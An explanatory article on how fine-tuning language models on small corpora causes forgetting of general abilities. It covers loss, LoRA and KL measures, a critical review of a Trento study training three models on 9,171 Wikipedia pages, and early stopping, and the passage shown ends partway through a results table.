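# How fine-tuning a language model on a small corpus can erode its general abilities, and how to detect it

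## Fine-tuning, forgetting and how they are measured

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Its developer sets the network's weights, usually billions of numbers, by training it on an enormous body of writing, which is called pretraining. Companies and researchers often fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further, on a much smaller body of text such as a firm's manuals or a few thousand encyclopedia pages. Fine-tuning usually makes the model better at material like the new data, but it can also weaken abilities the model already had, even ones unrelated to that data. Researchers call this loss forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. They measure it against the starting model, which is the model as it was before fine-tuning, whether or not its developer had already trained it to follow instructions.

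### What a training step does

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability assigned to the token that actually comes next. If p is 0.9, the loss is 0.11, and if p is 0.25, it is 1.39. The average loss over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss, and its exponential is the perplexity. An average loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, which is about as much uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

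The training program then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change as each weight increases. It adjusts the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient, and the learning rate scales the size of the adjustment. Each step uses a batch of examples, and an epoch is one full pass over the data. With 3,200 documents in batches of 32, an epoch takes 100 steps.

Continued pretraining uses the same procedure as pretraining, but on different documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with the answers it should give, and the loss normally counts only the answer tokens.

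Both kinds of fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the usual lower-memory method. It freezes a layer's weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes with W + γBA, where γ is a fixed scaling factor. This leaves r(d₁ + d₂) trainable weights, where d₁ and d₂ are the dimensions of W and r is the rank, the smaller dimension of A and B (Kalajdzievski, 2024, *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 trainable weights instead of 16.8 million.

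A model fine-tuned with LoRA can forget even though its original weights W are frozen, because its answers come from the sum W + γBA, which changes during training. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, fine-tuned a model of 205 million parameters on mathematical text and found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Overfitting is a different problem

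A model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that its predictions on unseen text of the same kind get worse. The sign is that training loss keeps falling while held-out loss rises. Held-out loss is the loss on text from the fine-tuning domain that the trainer kept out of training. Forgetting shows up on material outside that domain. Overfitting and forgetting can each happen without the other, as these invented numbers illustrate. MMLU tests knowledge, and BoolQ tests reading.

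| | Training loss | Held-out loss | MMLU | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.40 | 2.40 | 60% | 80% |
| After run A | 1.20 | 2.70 | 60% | 80% |
| After run B | 2.10 | 2.15 | 52% | 71% |

Run A overfitted, but the two general tests detected no forgetting. Run B improved on both training and held-out text from the new domain, but lost eight or nine points on each general test. This difference matters for early stopping, which ends training, or returns to an earlier checkpoint, when a monitored measure, usually held-out loss, stops improving. In run B held-out loss was still improving, so early stopping based on it would not have caught the forgetting. This situation is realistic, since Kalajdzievski studied training before overfitting sets in and found substantial forgetting.

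Benchmark accuracy is the most common measure of forgetting, but it can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on recent web pages and tested it on true/false questions about older news. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points, but 8.5% of the questions went from right to wrong and 8.2% from wrong to right. Such changes are called flips. Some of the answers that became wrong were surely lucky guesses to begin with, so 8.5% is not an exact measure of how many facts the model forgot.

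KL divergence is a finer measure than accuracy because it compares the probabilities themselves. For each possible output, it multiplies the starting model's probability p by ln(p/q), where q is the fine-tuned model's probability, and then adds up the results. Suppose the starting model gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives 0.6 and 0.4. Both models prefer "yes", so accuracy is unchanged, but the divergence is 0.23. Marek and colleagues similarly define forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data. The drawback of this sensitivity is that a corrected mistake also counts as a change.

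### Why training on one text changes answers about another

A language model uses the same weights for many subjects, so a training step that improves its predictions on an article about Belgian railways also changes weights it uses to answer questions about enzymes.

A toy model with two weights shows how training on a new question can change an old answer. The model multiplies two inputs by the weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the products. With both weights at 0.5, the input (1, 1) gives 1, which is the right answer to an old question. A new question has the input (1, 0) and the right answer 1.5, but the model gives 0.5. Training raises w₁ to 1.5 and leaves w₂ alone, because the input to w₂ was 0. The new answer is now right, but the old one has changed from 1 to 2, even though the old question wasn't in the training data. If the new input had been (1, −1), with a right answer of 1, training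 would have moved the weights to (1, 0) and the old answer would still be 1. Shared weights make interference possible, and the amount depends on how much the new inputs overlap with the old ones.

In a network with billions of weights nobody can follow the arithmetic this way. A standard approximation from calculus describes the overall effect instead:

L(θ+Δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

Here θ is the starting model's weights, and Δ is the change fine-tuning makes to each of them. L is the loss on old data, such as a sample of pretraining text, so the left-hand side is the old-data loss after fine-tuning. The gradient g is the list of slopes of L with respect to each weight before fine-tuning, and g·Δ is the sum of each slope times the matching change. The Hessian H is a square table of how each slope changes as each weight changes, which describes the curvature of the loss. ΔᵀHΔ is the curvature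 in the direction of Δ times the squared length of Δ.

If a single weight has g = 0 and a curvature of 4, moving it by 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02. Moving it by 0.3 raises the loss by ½ × 4 × 0.3² = 0.18, nine times as much for three times the distance. With a curvature of only 0.04, the longer move raises the loss by 0.0018, so how much a model forgets depends on curvature as well as distance.

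Setting g to zero is a reasonable first guess, because long pretraining has already flattened the slope. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2020) makes this assumption for networks that learn one task after another, and derives that forgetting is at most half the largest curvature times the squared distance the weights move. This bound is exact for one weight but tends to be loose for many, because the weights seldom move in the most sharply curved direction. In the paper's experiments on scrambled images of handwritten digits, training settings that favour flat regions of the loss for both tasks gave a forgetting score of 1.6, compared with 19.4 for settings that do not.

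Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the formula on 60-million-parameter language models that they fine-tuned on code. Its predictions were close to the observed loss when the fine-tuning learning rate was small, but they usually overestimated the damage when it was large. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why small changes to the weights tend to do little damage than for predicting how much damage a large change will do.

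The slope term can also matter. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) points out that an optimiser's update rule does not fix the sign of g·Δ. The current gradient for a new task can lower the loss on an old one while gradients accumulated from earlier steps raise it.

### Six general benchmarks and their floors

Researchers use general benchmarks, which are tests unrelated to the fine-tuning data, to find out which abilities have declined, because loss on old text does not show this. Six benchmarks appear very often in work on forgetting, and in all of them the model chooses from a fixed set of answers.

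| Benchmark | What it asks | Options | Chance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | School, university and professional questions in 57 subjects | 4 | 25% |
| SocialIQA | What people in an everyday situation feel, want or do next | 3 | 33% |
| HellaSwag | Which ending best continues a short description | 4 | 25% |
| ARC | School science questions, in an Easy and a Challenge set | nearly always 4 | about 25% |
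| BoolQ | A yes/no question about a passage from Wikipedia | 2 | 50% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday general knowledge | 5 | 20% |

ARC is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which has nothing to do with the visual puzzle test of the same initials.

The 50% chance score is misleading for BoolQ because about 62% of the answers are "yes". Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) built the test from real Google queries, which were not evenly split between the two answers. A model that always answers "yes" therefore scores about 62%, and one that always answers "no" scores about 38%. When a fine-tuned model scores near either figure, it is worth counting its "yes" answers before drawing conclusions about its reading comprehension.

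The score expected from guessing also limits how much forgetting a test can register. A model that starts at 28% on MMLU can lose only three points before it reaches the 25% expected from guessing, so a two-point drop looks small but removes most of its margin above chance. Small models often start this low, so an unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence that they kept their knowledge.

### Reading a letter or comparing probabilities

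Testers score multiple-choice questions in two ways, which can disagree after fine-tuning. The first is to let the model write an answer and look for a letter in it. This is close to how people use a model, but it marks a correct answer wrong if the scoring program does not recognise its format. The second is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the options and take the most probable one as its answer. Depending on the benchmark, the tester compares the letters A to D or the full text of each option, often with a correction for length.

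Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is B. The starting model gives B a probability of 0.60, gives A, C and D 0.10 each, and leaves 0.10 for everything else in the vocabulary. It is marked right both by a program that looks for a letter in its output and by a comparison of the four options' probabilities. After fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles, B has 0.14, the other three letters have 0.02 each, and the remaining 0.80 has gone to words that might open a paragraph. The model will now most likely write prose, so the program marks it wrong. The comparison still picks B, whose share of the probability on the four letters has risen slightly, from 0.67 to 0.70.

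*A Step Towards Forgetting* separates the total probability a model puts on the old answers from its ability to tell them apart. In its experiments, models from three families learned a series of text-classification tasks. The total fell in every run, but the models usually got better at telling the old answers apart. A test that reads the model's answer letter would record this as forgetting, even though one that compares the probabilities of the options might record a gain. The right test depends on the purpose. The drop matters to somebody who needs usable answers, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the knowledge is gone.

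### From addition facts to large models

Catastrophic forgetting is much older than language models. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one, until it got them all right. They then trained it on the 17 that involve adding two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of training on the new ones. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one forget the old list gradually. McCloskey and Cohen traced the difference to the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise.

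Even then, some results suggested that forgetting was not always so severe. French describes networks that seemed to have forgotten everything but relearned it very quickly, though later work found deeper losses. He also cites work by Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington in which the interference disappeared when a network had first been trained on a broad sample of a highly structured domain. Pretrained language models have arguably had this kind of training.

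Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned open models of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters on five tasks in a row: simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing questions, writing explanations and writing headlines. They trained for three epochs on each task at a learning rate of 0.00002. The largest version of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model already trained on instructions, fell from 33.1% to 25.6% on MMLU, from 59.2% to 49.2% on a set of reasoning tests that includes HellaSwag and BoolQ, and from 48.8% to 33.1% on reading comprehension. LLaMA-7B, which had no instruction training, fell from 37.3% to 24.1% on MMLU.

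The study also reported that larger models forgot more, a finding people still quote. For knowledge, much of that result is explained by the fact that MMLU scores rarely fall far below the level of guessing. The four sizes of BLOOMZ started between 27% and 33% and all finished between 23.8% and 25.6%, at or near that level, so the largest model had the most points to lose. Luo and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. They tested only one order of tasks. They also found that mixing general instruction data into the training reduced the losses.

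Later work qualifies these early findings. A survey table in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists the MMLU loss of about 10% from Luo and colleagues, a loss of about 2% from another study, and a third study that traced most of the decline to a lost ability to follow instructions. Öncel and colleagues continued the pretraining of six models on billions of tokens of recent web text and found that the average over thirteen benchmarks, including all six in the table above, stayed within one percentage point of the starting model. Their data had an advantage because most of its web addresses had already appeared in earlier crawls, so training also repeated some of the old material. Training on a small, narrow corpus can erode general abilities quickly. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), training on 9,171 Wikipedia pages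 immediately lowered accuracy on unrelated tasks under nearly every training strategy.

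## Ten passes over 9,171 Wikipedia pages

Seyed Mahed Mousavi, Simone Alghisi and Giuseppe Riccardi of the University of Trento trained three language models on 9,171 Wikipedia pages to find out whether a falling loss means a model is learning the facts in its training text. Their January 2026 paper, *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, reports how the models did after each epoch on questions about facts from the pages and on unrelated multiple-choice questions. Perplexity fell throughout, but recall of the facts went up and down. Some of the paper's conclusions go further than its tables support, and parts of the design make it hard to tell what the models lost.

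### Choosing the pages

The pages come from Dolma, an open pretraining corpus of three trillion tokens. The researchers used name-recognition software to count how many of the 6.14 million documents in Dolma's Wikipedia section mention each person and place. They then picked 50 people and 50 places. Half of each group are very common names, such as Bob Dylan and Texas. The other half are less common, such as Rafael Nadal and Patna, but each still appears in at least 1,000 documents.

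For each name, the researchers took its main Wikipedia page and the 99 other pages that mention it most often. Removing duplicates left 9,171 pages. They then replaced every page with its current version, downloaded on 2 January 2025.

The models' pretraining data probably included older versions of most of these pages. OLMo's developers pretrained it on Dolma itself. Meta does not publish the training data of its Llama models, but the *LLaMA 3.2 1B* model card gives a cutoff of December 2023, so the new versions contain about a year of later edits. The researchers chose pages with a familiar style and familiar subjects so that an unfamiliar style could not explain a failure to learn new facts.

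Repeated old material may have protected the models of Öncel and colleagues from forgetting, but most of the Trento models forgot a great deal even though they also trained on updated versions of old pages. The obvious difference is breadth, since the Trento researchers repeated one small set of pages ten times instead of drawing on billions of tokens from the web.

### The training runs

The three models were OLMo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, all already trained to follow instructions. The Trento researchers still presented the pages as plain text, without the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's in a conversation. They cut the pages into segments of at most 2,048 tokens and trained on two segments at a time for ten epochs. If every page yields at least one segment, each epoch takes more than 4,500 steps.

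All the runs applied rank-64 LoRA only to the query and value matrices of the attention layers. These layers combine information from different tokens. The query matrix helps determine how much weight each earlier token gets, and the value matrix determines what information that token contributes. Everything else stayed frozen, including the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters.

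The learning rate was 0.0001 for both Llama models and 0.00001 for OLMo. The researchers chose these values because they gave lower perplexity in preliminary runs. This sits a little awkwardly with the paper's main argument, that perplexity is a poor guide to learning.

### The test questions

To test recall of facts, the researchers had GPT-4o draft 20 questions about each name from its main page. They reviewed the drafts by hand and kept ten per name, or 1,000 in all. Some questions are about the present, such as who holds an office, and others are about a stated period in the past or a link between two names. The set also includes pairs of questions that have the same meaning but different wording, to test whether the model answers consistently.

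The score for each reply is the share of words in the reference answer that also appear in the reply. If the reference is "Prime Minister of Japan" and the model writes "the Japanese prime minister", the reply matches two of the four words and scores 50%. Extra words don't lower the score, although the researchers capped replies at 25 tokens. The questions cover anything on the current page, including facts that have been true for decades, so a starting model can already answer many of them. Fact recall therefore measures both old and new knowledge.

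To test general ability, the researchers used 1,400 questions from MMLU and 100 from SocialIQA. The paper calls the 1,400 the full MMLU set, but MMLU's test set has about 14,000 questions, so either they used a sample or the figure is a misprint. The SocialIQA questions probably come from the same laboratory's earlier audit of that test. In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025) found faults such as ambiguous wording in 576 of 1,954 questions and kept the other 1,378. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 79% on the cleaned set, almost the same as the 78% it scored in this study before fine-tuning.

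The prompt included an instruction to reply with only a letter. A short program then took the first A, B, C or D in the reply as the answer, or the first A, B or C for SocialIQA.

### Scores over ten epochs

These are the results for plain LoRA. Epoch 0 is the starting model, and all columns except perplexity are percentages.

| Model | Epoch | Perplexity | Fact recall | MMLU | SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
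| OLMo 7B | 0 | – | 41 | 50 | 78 |
| | 2 | 8.28 | 45 | 45 | 63 |
| | 4 | 8.05 | 41 | 45 | 68 |
| | 6 | 7.89 | 39 | 44 | 68 |
| | 8 | 7.76 | 38 | 44 | 66 |
| | 10 | 7.65 | 35 | 43 | 69 |
| Llama 8B | 0 | – | 52 | 66 | 78 |
| | 2 | 7.16 | 52 | 47 | 61 |
| | 4 | 6.54 | 48 | 50 | 56 |
| | 6 | 6.12 | 51 | 46 | 54 |
| | 8 | 5.80 | 51 | 46 | 46 |
| | 10 | 5.56 | 51 | 38 | 51 |
| Llama 1B | 0 | – | 30 | 40 | 59 |
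| | 2 | 11.66 | 35 | 28 | 44 |
| | 4 | 11.06 | 40 | 23 | 31 |
| | 6 | 10.73 | 40 | 27 | 36 |
| | 8 | 10.49 | 40 | 25 | 31 |
| | 10 | 10.30 | 40 | 24 | 27 |

The results support the central claim of *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* well. OLMo's perplexity improved at every step, but its fact recall rose by four points and then fell by ten, leaving it worse at answering questions about the pages than before it trained on them. Choosing the checkpoint by lowest perplexity would have selected the one with the lowest recall.

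The paper does not mention any held-out pages, so the meaning of the falling perplexity is less clear. If the researchers measured it on the training pages, some of the improvement may be memorisation, and the runs may have overfitted without any sign of it in these numbers.

The claim that the models rarely consolidate new facts is harder to reconcile with the results for Llama 1B, whose recall rose by ten points and was still at 40% six epochs later. The paper's evidence of instability in this model comes mostly from individual names. A name counts as acquired when average recall over its ten questions reaches 60%, and as forgotten when the average drops below 60% again. By this rule, Llama 1B forgot five or six names at each of the reported epochs from 4 to 10. But one changed answer can move a name's average by up to ten points, so a name near 60% can count as acquired and then forgotten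 with little change in the model's recall.

General ability fell early in all three models, but their scores then followed different patterns. In the paper's table, OLMo's average over MMLU and SocialIQA dropped from 64% to 54% by epoch 2 and then stayed between 55% and 56%. Its MMLU score fell by another two points, while its SocialIQA score regained six of the 15 points it had lost. This is not the monotonic, or unbroken, decline that the paper describes. Llama 8B's average did keep falling, from 72% to 54%, 53%, 50%, 46% and finally 44%. Llama 1B was scoring at the level of guessing by epoch 4, which left no room for a further drop on these tests.

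The averages can mislead because they give SocialIQA's 100 questions the same weight as MMLU's 1,400. Sampling error on 100 questions is about five points either way, so MMLU is the better guide. OLMo lost seven of its 25 points above chance on MMLU, Llama 8B lost 28 of its 41, and Llama 1B lost its whole margin.

### A hundred epochs on a hundred pages

To test whether ten epochs were too few for the model to learn the facts, the researchers trained Llama 1B for 100 epochs on only the main pages of the 100 names. Fact recall peaked at 37–38% between epochs 3 and 5, then fell to 20–23% and stayed there, below the starting model's 30%. The average score on the two tests of general questions fell from 50% to under 30% within ten epochs and never recovered. Guessing would give an average of about 29%.

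The researchers conclude that longer training makes forgetting worse. But they changed the corpus as well as the number of epochs, and comparison with the main experiment suggests that the corpus mattered. A hundred passes over 100 pages make 10,000 page readings. Ten passes over 9,171 pages make more than 91,000, yet the same model still had a recall of 40% afterwards. Main pages are longer than most, so the difference in the amount of text is smaller than these counts suggest. Even so, repeating a few pages seems to have damaged recall more than the total amount of training did. Overfitting would explain this, since a model can learn to reproduce its training pages word for word and still fail when asked about the same facts in different words.

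General ability collapsed after even less training. Ten epochs on 100 pages were enough, which is 1,000 page readings, or about a ninth of one epoch on the full corpus.

### Five training strategies

The researchers also tried four variations on plain LoRA:

- Structured annotation puts tags around the names of people, groups, organisations and places in the training text, to help the model connect different forms of the same name.
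- Curriculum learning leaves out the pages of every name whose recall reached 60% in the previous epoch, and brings them back if recall drops.
- Stepwise regularisation penalises the model for moving away from its own state one epoch earlier.
- Pre-training regularisation penalises it for moving away from the starting model.

Both penalties use KL divergence. At epoch t the training program minimises

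L = cross-entropy + λ · KL(reference model ‖ current model)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers used λ = 1 for the stepwise version and λ = 10 for the penalty towards the starting model. They calculated the divergence on the Wikipedia pages themselves. The penalty therefore never directly compared the two models' answers to general questions.

The scores after ten epochs were as follows, in per cent.

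| | OLMo facts | OLMo MMLU | Llama 8B facts | Llama 8B MMLU | Llama 1B facts | Llama 1B MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41 | 50 | 52 | 66 | 30 | 40 |
| Plain LoRA | 35 | 43 | 51 | 38 | 40 | 24 |
| Structured annotation | 37 | 44 | 45 | 38 | 33 | 22 |
| Curriculum learning | 36 | 45 | 47 | 51 | 39 | 25 |
| KL penalty, previous epoch | 42 | 45 | 54 | 50 | 36 | 34 |
| KL penalty, starting model | 43 | 50 | 53 | 64 | 32 | 41 |

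The tags brought no clear benefit. They greatly lowered perplexity, to 3.62 on Llama 8B compared with 5.56 for plain LoRA, but this is probably because closing tags are very easy to predict. Curriculum learning preserved some of Llama 8B's MMLU score at epoch 10 and made little difference to the other two models.

The KL penalty towards the starting model was the only strategy that protected general ability in all three. According to the paper, methods that prevent disruption to other skills also prevent the model from learning new facts. Llama 1B fits this description. With plain LoRA, it gained ten points of fact recall, but its MMLU score fell to the level of guessing. With the penalty, it kept its MMLU score but gained only two points of recall.

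Llama 8B doesn't fit this pattern. With the penalty, it finished at 64% on MMLU, compared with 38% for plain LoRA, and its fact recall was two points higher. Plain LoRA lost 28 points on MMLU, yet its recall was no better than the penalised run's at any reported epoch. This does not prove that Llama 8B could learn without forgetting, because it learned very little under any strategy. Its best checkpoint, from the stepwise run at epoch 9, was only three points above the starting model.

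For OLMo, the penalty for diverging from the starting model gave the best recall at epoch 10, but an earlier checkpoint from the stepwise run was better. At epoch 2, that run had raised recall from 41% to 49% and lost one point on MMLU. SocialIQA fell by seven points, which is seven questions and could be noise. By epoch 6, recall had fallen back to 43%. So the researchers are right that no strategy combined stable learning with stable general ability. The evidence for the stronger claim, that a model can't learn new facts without losing something else, comes mainly from Llama 1B.

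It also relies on a single penalty strength. The researchers say λ = 10 and λ = 1 performed best but do not report scores for other values. A weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model might have allowed more learning.

These runs also provide some of the best evidence that perplexity is misleading. Llama 8B ended with a perplexity of 5.56 with plain LoRA and 7.85 with the penalty. Plain LoRA looks much better by that measure, but the penalised model scored 26 points higher on MMLU and did slightly better on the facts.

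### How much the models could have learned

Small gains from this kind of training are common. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) cites five earlier papers to support the claim that teaching a model a specific set of facts by continued pretraining is difficult. To find out what gain was possible, the Trento researchers compared their best checkpoints with retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt without changing the model's weights. They searched all the pages, then only the 100 main pages, and finally gave the model the right page for each question. The table shows fact recall in per cent, averaged over common and less common names.

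| | Starting model | Best fine-tuned checkpoint | Search all pages | Search main pages | Right page given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 41 | 49 | 51.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 |
| Llama 8B | 52 | 55 | 59 | 65.5 | 68.5 |
| Llama 1B | 30 | 41.5 | 50 | 56.5 | 60 |

Retrieval had higher average recall than fine-tuning in every comparison. The paper says retrieval consistently outperforms fine-tuning, but OLMo's best fine-tuned checkpoint reached 60% recall for 33 names, while retrieval from all the pages did so for only 25. Part of the difficulty was evidently finding the right page among thousands, since OLMo reached 60% for 42 names when it was given the right page.

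Even with the right page, no model scored above 69%. The answers were on the page, so the remaining errors must come from misreading it or from the strict word-by-word scoring. The realistic maximum is therefore 60–70%, which makes the fine-tuning results look less bad. Fine-tuning gave OLMo and Llama 1B nearly two-fifths of the improvement they got from the right page, and Llama 8B about a fifth.

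The paper also reports that fine-tuning mostly helped with common names and that less common ones showed little or no learning, but average recall rose about as much for both. At the best checkpoints, recall for common names rose by seven points in OLMo, three in Llama 8B and 12 in Llama 1B. For less common names it rose by nine, three and 11. The two groups differed in their starting points, as all three models were 16 points better on common names before fine-tuning. A common name at 55% needs only a small gain to count as acquired, while a less common one at 35% can improve by 20 points and still count as not learned.

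### Changes inside Llama 1B

The researchers looked for an explanation of the unstable recall in the "knowledge circuits" of Llama 1B. A circuit is the set of internal connections that matter most for a particular kind of answer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced EAP-IG, the method they used, which estimates how much the answer would change if a connection carried information from a different prompt. Each prompt asked for the head of state of one of 16 countries, and its altered version named a different country.

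At each epoch, the researchers selected the 50,000 connections with the strongest effect and compared them with those of the starting model. The overlap fell sharply after the first epoch and continued to fall. They conclude that training keeps rewriting the pathways that recall facts, which would explain why the models learn facts and then lose them.

One reason for doubt is that lists of this kind are unstable even when the model does not change. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) applied the same method to three unchanged models, including Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, and varied only the sample of prompts. On average, two circuits from the same model shared 56% of the connections found in either of them. The Trento researchers used the same countries at every epoch, so this figure is not a direct baseline for theirs, but they offer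 no baseline of their own. They repeated the analysis five times with practically identical results, which shows that the calculation is reproducible but not how much the circuit depends on the choice of prompts.

Overlap is also an indirect measure. Hanna and colleagues found that it is no substitute for testing whether a circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour by itself. The Trento researchers ran such a test, and in one result the starting model's circuit performed best in the last epochs. That fits poorly with their explanation, because the original pathways should have worked worse by then if training had overwritten them.

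The questions were not well suited to testing whether the models learned new facts either. Twelve of the 16 expected answers name people who took office before 2024. Three more (Donald Trump, Karol Nawrocki and Catherine Connolly) began their terms after the researchers had downloaded the pages. The only new fact tested that the models could have learned was that Masoud Pezeshkian is Iran's president.

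In an earlier study, *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies and found that the circuits became steadily more like the final one. The Trento researchers took their limit of 50,000 connections from Ou and colleagues, who had chosen it for two other models. The two findings are compatible because a circuit can move away from its original form, which the Trento team measured, while getting closer to its final form, which Ou and colleagues measured.

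### Lost knowledge or faulty answers

OLMo lost five points on MMLU by epoch 2, while Llama 1B lost 12 and Llama 8B lost 19. OLMo may have lost less because its pretraining data, Dolma, contained older versions of the same pages. Both Llama models also trained at ten times OLMo's learning rate, which could explain the whole difference. No run used the same rate for OLMo and a Llama model, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

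Separating lost knowledge from a lost habit of answering with a letter is just as hard. All three models had instruction training before their ten epochs on plain encyclopedia text. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, describes work by Jindal and colleagues in which this kind of training made instruction-tuned models forget how to follow instructions. The effect on a score can be large. *OLMo* (2024) reports that its 7B model scored 28.3% on MMLU before instruction training and 46.2% after it, with no solved examples in the prompt. Instruction training probably taught the model little about law or chemistry, so much of that gain must come from learning how to answer the questions.

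The scoring program searched only for a letter, so it could not distinguish between the two. The paper does not specify whether the program also accepted letters inside words. If it did, a reply that began with "Because" would count as B.

Some of Llama 1B's scores are lower than guessing would give, which suggests a problem with how it answered. After six epochs with structured annotation, it scored 21% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. On 1,400 questions, that gap is too large to be bad luck. It could have arisen if the model left the letter out of its replies or gave the same letter nearly every time. With plain LoRA, Llama 1B finished at 27% on SocialIQA, where guessing gives 33%. That gap is within the sampling error for 100 questions, but the prompt could also explain it. Each question in *SocialIQA* (2019) has three options, yet the prompt that the Trento researchers print for both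 tests asks for A, B, C or D. A model that picked one of four letters at random would be right only 25% of the time.

Between epochs 8 and 10 of curriculum learning, Llama 8B's scores recovered from 45% to 51% on MMLU and from 50% to 63% on SocialIQA. Two more passes over Wikipedia pages about celebrities and cities are unlikely to have retaught it the subjects in MMLU. More likely, it still had some of that knowledge at epoch 8 but failed to express it.

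Adding solved examples to the prompt could have shown how much of the drop came from damage to the habit of answering with a letter. NVIDIA's *Model Information*, a copy of Meta's test results, lists an MMLU score of 66.7% for Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training when the prompt contains five solved examples. The instruction-tuned version scored about the same in Trento without examples. If fine-tuning had mainly damaged this habit, five examples should have restored most of the 28 points that Llama 8B lost. Comparing the probabilities of the four letters would have been another check.

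Faulty letters can't explain the whole decline, though. The fact questions were answered in words, and extra words in a reply didn't lower the score, yet OLMo's recall fell from 45% to 35% over the last eight epochs. In the 100-epoch run, Llama 1B's recall of the pages it had trained on ended at least seven points below where it started.

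## Three experiments on stopping training early

The Trento models had already lost general ability by epoch 2, so an obvious remedy is to train for less time. Early stopping is the standard way to decide how long to train, but it is designed to prevent overfitting and protects a model's other abilities only under certain conditions.

### The usual procedure

Early stopping normally has four steps:

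1. Before training, the trainer sets aside part of the new data as a held-out set, also called a validation or development set.
2. At regular intervals, such as once an epoch, the training program measures the loss on this set and saves a checkpoint.
3. Training ends when the loss has not improved for a chosen number of evaluations in a row. This number is the patience.
4. The program restores the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss.

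If the patience is two and the held-out losses are 2.30, 2.20, 2.15, 2.16 and 2.18, training stops after the fifth evaluation and the program restores the checkpoint from the third.

The details depend on the software. In Keras, a popular training library, *EarlyStopping* monitors held-out loss by default but restores the best weights only if the user turns that option on. The version from Hugging Face, which publishes software for language models, lets the user choose the measure and counts patience in evaluations. A patience of three means 300 steps if the program evaluates every 100 steps, and three epochs if it evaluates once an epoch.

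A trainer can also complete the planned run and choose a checkpoint afterwards. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) compared this with stopping early on small classifiers and image models. With every checkpoint available, choosing by the measure of interest, such as accuracy, often worked at least as well as choosing by held-out loss. When the same measure was also used to decide when to stop, it sometimes did worse. A likely reason is that accuracy can stay flat for several evaluations and trigger the stop while the model is still improving.

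There is a simple argument for trusting held-out loss on the new domain. *NADS* (2026), a paper on selecting training data to limit forgetting, sets it out as a proof. Let R(t) be the true average loss on the new domain at checkpoint t, and let R̂(t) be the loss measured on the held-out set. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If t* is the checkpoint with the lowest measured loss and t′ the one with the lowest true loss, then

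R(t*) ≤ R̂(t*) + ε ≤ R̂(t′) + ε ≤ R(t′) + 2ε

The middle step holds because t* has the lowest measured loss of any checkpoint. If ε is 0.02, the chosen checkpoint's loss is within 0.04 of the best checkpoint's. But every term in the argument is a loss on the new domain, so the result would be the same even if the model's MMLU score had collapsed.

### New facts and old ones

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied how teaching a model new facts through SFT affects its existing knowledge. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model without instruction training, and short questions that it had to answer from memory, such as where a person was born or who founded a company.

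They first tested what the starting model knew. For each question they wrote ten prompts with different solved examples, and from each prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They counted a fact as well known if all ten of the most probable answers were right, partly known if only some of them were, weakly known if only random samples were right, and unknown if none of the 170 answers was right.

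Each training set had 6,142 questions, so an epoch took about 48 steps. The researchers trained each model for 50 epochs, by which point it answered all its training questions correctly. They compared each final model with its checkpoint from 5 to 10 epochs in that had the best accuracy on a development set. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Facts in the training set | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 epochs | Well-known facts, early stop | Well-known facts, 50 epochs |
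|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Partly known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
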